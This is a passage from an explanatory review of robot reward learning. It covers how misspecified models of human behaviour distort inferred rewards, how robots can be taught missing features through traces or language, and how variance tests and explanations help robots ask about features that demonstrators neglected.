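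They also concede that their method can't tell a missing feature from an error in the Boltzmann model. Such errors can matter more than ordinary noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases such as short-sightedness and optimism, and compared learners that knew the bias with learners that treated it as noise. Treating it as noise sometimes gave a worse reward estimate than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner using the Boltzmann model concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

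In many of these simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. With the right model, biased behaviour can even be more informative than rational behaviour. In a continuous driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferred speed, while those who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The cosine similarity between inferred and true weights, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was 0.999 for the three-step planners and 0.350 for the seven-step planners.

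The learner's model also includes the options it assumes the person chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated a person who only considered paths that ended at a goal square. The best of these paths crossed some lava, although a path that never reached the goal could have avoided it. A robot that assumed the person had considered and rejected the lava-free path inferred a badly wrong reward. In the worst kind of case they identified, the robot infers the opposite of what it should.

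A similar error could affect β̂, which depends on the smallest push that would have worked. If the person can't push in that direction from where they are sitting, their actual push will look wasteful even when the robot has every relevant feature.

### When a small error in the model stays small

No model of human behaviour is exact, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a nearly correct one can give a very inaccurate reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, in every state and under every reward. The recorded actions are this person's most likely ones, yet the squared error in the maximum-likelihood reward weights is more than half of the largest possible.

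Under the true reward only, the construction makes the person especially likely to take the exact actions in the dataset, within intervals so narrow that the overall probabilities hardly change. The learner's model of the person omits these spikes in likelihood, so it infers a different reward from the actions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's quirks would have to coincide with the recorded data.

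They also prove a reassuring result for better-behaved cases:

E‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (2/c) E[ KL(person ‖ model) ].

Here ŵ is the inferred weight vector and w is the true one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices, averaged over the states the person visits. The result requires the log-probability of every action to be strongly concave in the weights, with curvature of at least c, for both the person and the model. It also assumes that the data identify the true weights.

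Concavity fails if raising a reward makes an action less attractive and then more attractive again. In Hong and colleagues' counterexample, moving up from the centre of a small grid is optimal when a reward is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

The constant c can be small. For the runner that stands, jogs or sprints, the curvature in the flattest direction was 1/9 at zero weights. If we treat each trajectory as a single choice, 2/c is at least 18. A divergence of 0.01 then gives a bound of 0.18 or more on the squared error, so the bound cannot guarantee a typical error below 0.42.

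A missing feature usually causes a larger error than that. In the choice between A and B, a model with the correct weight of zero on x predicts that the person picks B half of the time. The person actually picks B 88 per cent of the time, a divergence of 0.33. A better model of human biases would not reduce this divergence, because the learner would still lack the feature u.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model approached the demonstrator's behaviour. The team tested simulated biases in grid worlds and in a lunar landing game with continuous states and actions. They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. These results are encouraging, but each experiment inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so none could show weight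 shifting from one feature to another, which is the main danger when a feature is missing.

### Teaching the feature by hand

Since β does not identify what is wrong, the robot has to get the missing information from the person. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this called Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL). When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a feature. The person does so with feature traces, movements along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they hold the arm directly above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat this from other heights and in other directions.

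A neural network φ learns from the order of the states in each trace. Training applies the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of states, so that the earlier state in each pair tends to get the higher value. A second term in the loss pushes the starts of all traces toward the same high value and the ends toward the same low one. A person doesn't have to assign a value to any state, and a few traces provide a lot of data, since ten traces of 31 states each (about the average length in the experiments) contain 4,650 ordered pairs.

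The robot then rescales the feature, adds it to the reward with a weight of zero, and returns to the push it could not explain. It updates the weight from that push and plans a new trajectory.

The order of the states does not fully determine the feature. If φ falls steadily from 1 to 0 along every trace, so does φ². But where φ is 0.5, φ² is 0.25, so a linear reward that weighs the feature against height will trade them off differently depending on which version is learned. People can give percentages for the start and end of a trace, which supplies some of the missing information.

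Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a real robot arm, using traces from an expert, and compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 random positions the arm could reach. Four traces were enough to learn distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. The feature for avoiding the space between two objects needed more, and the network learned only the general shape of that feature from ten traces.

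The network also picked up accidental correlations when its input included the hand's orientation as well as the 27 numbers giving the positions of the joints and objects. The researchers therefore trained each feature on positions alone or orientation alone. This problem would be much harder to solve with images, which have thousands of correlated inputs.

Because of the pandemic, a study with 12 novices used a simulator, in which they dragged the robot's arm with a mouse. After some practice, each participant gave ten traces for each of three features. The learned features had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of an untrained network. However, the participants all had a technical background, and the experimenters told them which features to teach, whereas someone correcting a robot at home would have to work out what it was missing.

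### Traces against a deep reward network

The main baseline was maximum-entropy IRL with a deep network that learns the whole reward from demonstrations. When only one feature was missing, this network also received the features the robot already had. A demonstration contained about twice as many states as a trace, so the deep network had more data.

| Task | Input for FERL | Input for deep IRL | Reward closer to the true one |
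|---|---|---|---|
| One feature missing, expert teacher | Up to 10 traces, plus pushes | Up to 10 demonstrations | FERL |
| One feature missing, novice traces | 10 simulated traces, plus expert pushes | Expert demonstrations on the real arm | FERL |
| One to three features from scratch, expert teacher | Up to 10 traces and 1 demonstration per feature | Up to 10 demonstrations per feature | FERL overall |
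| One to three features from scratch, novice traces | 10 simulated traces per feature, plus expert demonstrations | Expert demonstrations on the real arm | No reliable difference |

In the third row, the deep network learned the reward well when it depended only on distance from the table, but less well when it depended on two or three features. With one feature missing, more demonstrations did not consistently improve the network, and its results depended heavily on which demonstrations it received.

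Bobu and colleagues give better evidence of reward recovery than most of the studies so far. They scaled the learned and true rewards to between 0 and 1 and compared them directly at 10,000 test states, many of them far from any trace or demonstration. With expert-taught features, they also planned trajectories between 100 random pairs of start and end points. The trajectories from FERL's rewards scored better under the true reward than the other method's, except in the single-feature task, where the two did about equally well.

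However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning algorithm. Traces identify which aspect of the task matters, while the deep network has to infer this from demonstrations that mix several aspects. The advantage therefore comes largely from asking people for more useful information, and errors in two or three features taught by novices were enough to remove it. The experiments measured rewards after the feature had been taught, so they do not show how often a robot using the β̂ threshold would request a feature unnecessarily or fail to request one it needed.

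### Describing the feature in words

Bobu and colleagues expected some features to be hard to trace. People may not know how to move an arm steadily from "comfortable" to "uncomfortable", and a rule with a sharp boundary doesn't decrease gradually, so there is no gradual change to demonstrate. Recent work uses language to get this kind of information. *Masked IRL* (2025), for instance, combines demonstrations with language to infer which reward a person intends.

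*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) keeps FERL's division between features and weights but replaces the traces with spoken or written corrections. The corrections revise the set of features, demonstrations then set the weights, and the two steps repeat. The argument for this division is that people can say directly what matters, but demonstrations better show how much it matters compared with other things.

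In Hwang and colleagues' cube experiment, stated reasons helped the robot ignore colour, which supports the first half of that argument. Language can also direct attention to a feature that the robot already has but learned poorly, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

An instruction such as "Keep the cup low" identifies height as the missing feature, but leaves unclear whether low means two centimetres above the table or twenty, and whether the cup may rise to clear an obstacle. A trace shows where the feature is high and low without naming it. A robot that receives only the instruction has to get those values from a language model's general knowledge or from further demonstrations, and either may differ from what the person meant.

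## Features that demonstrations cover badly

A robot that already has a feature for distance to a laptop can still learn the wrong weight for it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person wants the cup to stay upright and well away from the laptop. Controlling everything at once is hard, so the person concentrates on the cup and passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot then learns to keep the cup upright but goes uncomfortably close to the laptop. Distance to the laptop is an underspecified feature, meaning that the robot can measure it and the person cares about it, but the demonstrations convey it poorly.

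Ordinary IRL gives a low weight to a feature that varies across demonstrations, because it assumes that people control whatever matters to them. *Shades of Success* (2026) describes other methods for learning from demonstrations that similarly treat consistency as a sign that a variable is relevant. But a variable may be relevant even if it changes between demonstrations.

### Indifference and inattention

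The previous section used one number, β, for a person's overall reliability. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own βᵢ, which measures how much attention the person paid to it:

P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ) ).

If βᵢ is zero, the term for feature i disappears, so every value of wᵢ gives the demonstrations the same probability. The term also disappears if the person paid full attention but wᵢ is zero.

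As an invented example, suppose the cup can be upright or tilted and its route can be far from the laptop or near it, which gives four possible trajectories. Being upright and being far each count as 1, and their opposites as 0. The person gives uprightness a weight of 1 and an attention of 3, so the cup is upright in 95 per cent of demonstrations. The share of routes that are far from the laptop depends on the other two numbers:

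| Weight on distance | Attention to distance | Routes far from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 50% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.17 | 3 | 62% |

The second, third and fourth people want different things but behave identically. The last two rows show that the problem also arises when attention is above zero. Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects behaviour, so a person who cares a lot about a feature but gives it little attention looks like an attentive person who cares a little. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help to distinguish them.

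Economists have a similar problem with surveys in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, a study of health surveys, explains that people may ignore an attribute because it doesn't matter to them or because they are simplifying a complicated choice. It calls for better models to separate attention from differences in preference.

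One way to separate them is to know the reward in advance. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who wanted to reach a goal without hitting parked cars, but who differed in how readily they noticed ice. Because the reward is known, driving over ice is evidence that the driver overlooked it. Even then, some biases were hard to estimate. A tendency to ignore parked cars had little effect on the driving, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that the simulated drivers usually attended to them anyway. In IRL the reward is unknown, so the missing information has to come from the person.

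### Finding the doubtful features

Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), the method in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, uses variance to decide what to ask about. It sums each feature along each demonstration and computes the variance of these totals across demonstrations. A large variance suggests that the person was not controlling the feature, whatever the reason.

A variance that is large for one feature may be small for another, so the researchers simulate people who attend to every possible combination of features and ignore the rest. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each simulated person and record each feature's variance. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for when people attend to it and one for when they don't. Both are approximately chi-squared, the distribution that sample variances follow when the underlying values are normal. For each possible set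 of neglected features, ASQ multiplies the likelihoods of the observed variances, and it then picks the most probable set.

Suppose a feature's variance is typically 1 when the demonstrator attends to it and 4 when they don't. If ten demonstrations have a variance of 2.5, inattention is about nine times as likely as attention under the chi-squared formula. If the variance is 1.5, attention is about three times as likely as inattention. With only three demonstrations, a variance of 2.5 would mean inattention is just 1.6 times as likely as attention, so the test needs a reasonable number of demonstrations.

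The test can also miss a neglected feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* mentions training situations that never exercise a feature as one cause of underspecification. If the laptop always stood at the far edge of the table, its distance from the cup might hardly vary, and ASQ would treat that distance as something the person had carefully controlled. The method also assumes the variances are independent, although a route that avoids the laptop may also avoid the person sitting at it.

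Another difficulty is that ASQ classes each feature as either controlled or not. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) criticised a similar simplification in economics. The usual model gave each person either a weight of zero on an attribute or a single non-zero weight shared by everyone who considered it, and in one earlier study it implied that 90 per cent of people ignored cost. When the non-zero weights were allowed to vary between people, the estimated share who ignored an attribute fell substantially in three datasets, sometimes to zero. Many of the people the usual model classed as ignoring an attribute had probably cared about it a little. ASQ could likewise treat a feature that someone cares about mildly as one they ignore, though this mistake would only lead to an unnecessary question.

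Before testing the variances, ASQ removes irrelevant features, because people don't control features they don't care about, such as the distance to an apple. It uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to predict from a description of the task whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary.

### Asking for another demonstration

The robot then names the doubtful feature, for example "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. A person who concentrates on the laptop may pay less attention to the cup, so ASQ models the old and new demonstrations separately. It assumes that the person paid little attention to the doubtful feature in the old set and close attention to it in the new one, and the reverse for every other feature. It uses the same reward weights for both sets.

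In the four-trajectory example, the person has a weight of 1 on both features, keeping the cup upright and keeping it far from the laptop. In ten initial demonstrations, the cup is upright 95 per cent of the time and far from the laptop half of the time. In three new ones, these shares are swapped. A learner that pools all 13 and assumes an attention of 3 throughout infers weights of about 0.57 for uprightness and 0.14 for distance, which makes uprightness seem four times as important as distance. If the learner instead assumes zero attention to the feature the person was neglecting in each set, it recovers a weight of 1 for both.

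The correction assumes that the person did what the robot asked, and that asking them to focus on a feature does not change how much they seem to care about it. Someone who is indifferent to the laptop may steer around it out of politeness when the robot mentions it, and ASQ would infer a preference. The researchers suggest a safer version in which the robot first asks whether the feature matters at all.

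### A small improvement with twelve people

In simulation, a seven-joint robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. Simulated people gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features (distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table and the cup's angle), then gave up to five more when asked. When the demonstrations ignored one feature, ASQ recovered a better reward than asking about random features did, and came close to a version that was told which feature was ignored. When they ignored two, ASQ still did better than random questions, by an amount that depended on the pair. It also did at least as well as random questions when the robot had four irrelevant features to filter out.

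Neglecting height above the table did little harm, because trajectories that were good in the other three respects tended to be good in this one too. An underspecified feature therefore does not always lead to bad behaviour.

These simulations test ASQ under favourable conditions, since the simulated people followed the attention model built into the learner. The scoring was also fairly lenient, because it used the learned reward only to rank a fixed set of unseen trajectories. The researchers averaged the true reward of the top 20 and divided by the range of true rewards in the set. A policy optimised on the learned reward could find much stranger trajectories, like the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

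Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Each gave three demonstrations in each of two tasks, under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed how it would currently carry the cup, or named the underspecified feature (the explanation condition). The learner combined these demonstrations with a fixed initial set, and used the special weighting only in the explanation condition.

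| What the robot did before asking | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The explanation condition was significantly better than each of the other two (p < 0.001), but the effect was small. A change of 0.021 is about 2 per cent of the range of true rewards, and the gap between the conditions is about 4 per cent.

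Most of that gap comes from the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations given after an explanation changed the score by −0.017, no better than in the other two conditions. With the weighting applied to all three, explanations kept a slight lead, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). So there is little evidence that explanations made the demonstrations themselves more useful. Their clearer benefit is justifying the weighting, since a robot that gives no explanation has no information about what the person was concentrating on.

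People who had only watched the robot often emphasised the wrong feature, whereas those given explanations overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named one. They also controlled the other features more loosely, as the attention model predicts. But on average they kept the arm hardly any farther from the named object than they did without guidance. Their average distances varied more from person to person, with the standard deviation rising from 0.022 to 0.099 when the robot asked about the person and from 0.062 to 0.137 when it asked about the laptop. Naming a feature does not tell people what kind of information about it the robot needs, so some participants tried to show a safe working distance and others moved as far away as possible.

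The study did not test the variance method, because the explanation always named the right feature. A robot that named the wrong one would waste the person's effort and then apply the wrong weighting. The researchers also told participants before each condition that all four features mattered. This was sensible for measuring the effect of guidance, but it left nobody in the study indifferent to any of the features. Whether the questions can separate indifference from inattention in real people remains untested.

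Explanations did not significantly reduce the workload people reported. Five participants preferred them, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Asking for another demonstration makes a person repeat the part of the task they have already struggled with. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the follow-up from October 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot show the person two trajectories and ask which is better.

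A robot that combines the answers with everything it learned from the demonstrations may be slow to correct its weight on a neglected feature, because the demonstrations can make it confident in a wrong value. In the four-trajectory example, a learner that assumes an attention of 3 would estimate the weight on distance as 0 from the first ten demonstrations, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. The true weight of 1 is nearly five standard deviations away, so the first few comparisons would barely move the estimate.

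The follow-up therefore approximates the posterior from the demonstrations by a Gaussian and changes it in three blocks before asking anything:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the information from the demonstrations.
- For doubtful features, it discards that information and starts from a flat prior.
- For irrelevant features, it holds the weights near zero.

The strength of the pull towards zero depends on the language model's answers. The robot queries the model ten times about whether a feature is relevant, then multiplies the share of "irrelevant" votes by the typical precision (one divided by the variance) of the well-taught weights. If those weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, a unanimous vote gives the irrelevant weight a standard deviation of 0.1, and a vote of six to four gives 0.13. A narrow majority therefore pulls the weight towards zero nearly as strongly as a unanimous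 vote.

The robot then chooses the comparison whose answer it expects to be most informative about the weights. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on that feature when answering.

In simulation, Merker and colleagues tested 20 combinations of task and neglected features. On average, the new prior improved the score over standard preference learning by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a task where the arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove. In that case, the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. Holding irrelevant weights near zero helped, but less than the full prior did, so much of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading information about the doubtful features.

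When the variance test wrongly flagged a feature whose weight the robot had learned well from the demonstrations, resetting that weight to an average of zero discarded useful information. The robot then did worse until enough comparisons had replaced that information.

Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. With one neglected feature, they improved performance at first, but it later declined. Someone who judges only the distance to the laptop gives no information about how to trade it off against spilling coffee. The method also limits the length of the weight vector w to 1, so as the weight on distance grows, the other weights have to shrink. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes more certain, but have not tested this.

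Another 12 people answered ten comparison questions in each of two tasks, with and without the new prior and with and without explanations. By the tenth question, the prior and the explanations had each improved the learned reward significantly, by similar amounts, and the two together worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

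Adding explanations to the standard prior eventually made it worse in simulation, but helped with real people. Ten questions may be too few for the decline to appear. Real people may also keep the other goals in mind when asked to focus on one, whereas the simulated people ignored them.

This is stronger evidence for explanations than the May study provides, but it still doesn't test the diagnosis, because the researchers gave the robot the correct division of features into the three groups. The initial demonstrations were also simulated, with attention to one feature set to exactly zero. Comparisons were much less physically demanding than guiding the arm was in the May study (3.8 against 31.7 on the same scale), although the difference in overall workload was not significant.

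### When the list of features is incomplete

Both studies assume that the robot's list contains every feature that matters. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), who reviewed more than 100 papers in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, call it unrealistic to specify all such features in advance. The variance test cannot detect a missing feature, because the robot has no values for that feature and so cannot compute its variance.

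A missing feature can also make the robot ask about the wrong thing. Suppose the person steers around a phone that is not on the robot's feature list. The cup's distance from the laptop then varies as the phone's position changes between demonstrations, so the robot asks about the laptop. Even if the person answers perfectly, the robot will learn nothing about the phone. The reliability estimate from the previous section might reveal that a feature is missing, so the two tests would complement each other.

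A feature can also be included but poorly defined. In a demonstration with a real robot arm carrying a knife, Merker and colleagues measured distance to the stove from the centre of the cooktop. The arm could therefore pass close to the stove's edge and still be measured as a safe distance away.

The language model can also remove features that matter. It is instructed to mark a feature as irrelevant when unsure, and to judge by what a typical person would want, so it is likely to discard an unusual preference, such as keeping coffee away from a particular marker pen. The four distractors in the coffee task (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker) were also an easy test, because the task description mentioned a fragile cup at risk of slipping and a person right beside the table.

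*Masked IRL* tested GPT-4o on a harder task, deciding which parts of a robot's state were relevant to an instruction. With clear instructions it found all the relevant parts, but about a fifth of its selections were irrelevant. With ambiguous instructions it missed 9 per cent of the relevant parts, and nearly half of its selections were irrelevant. Deleting everything the language model rejected worked poorly. Keeping the whole state and penalising changes in the reward when a rejected part changed worked better, because the demonstrations could then correct a mistake. The October method's pull towards zero has the same advantage over the May method, which drops rejected features altogether.

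### Features without names

The methods would need larger changes if the features were the activations of a neural network, because the variance of a single activation depends on how the network mixes information. Suppose the cup's angle and its distance from the laptop are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4. If a network stores their sum and difference, each divided by √2, both activations have a variance of 2.5 and neither stands out.

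We could instead look for neglected directions in the space of activations. For each direction, we would divide the variance in the demonstrations by the variance expected from a demonstrator who attends to nothing. Remixing the activations does not change the set of ratios, so we could still find the neglected direction. But ten demonstrations can vary in at most nine directions. With 64 activations, as in Bayesian REX, at least 55 directions would show no variation and so would look perfectly controlled.

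The language model could not judge whether activation 17 matters for carrying coffee, and a person could not demonstrate how to handle that activation. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes one way to return to named features, in reward models for language models. It trains the reward model to base its output on concepts that people understand, such as helpfulness and correctness, and requests the concept labels expected to be most informative. But someone still has to choose the concepts, so the list could again be incomplete.

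Comparisons depend least on the features having names. A robot can show a person two trajectories that differ mainly along a feature direction it is unsure about, and the person can choose between them without knowing what that direction represents. But the robot would lose the benefit of the explanations, and the person would have to weigh every difference between the trajectories at once.
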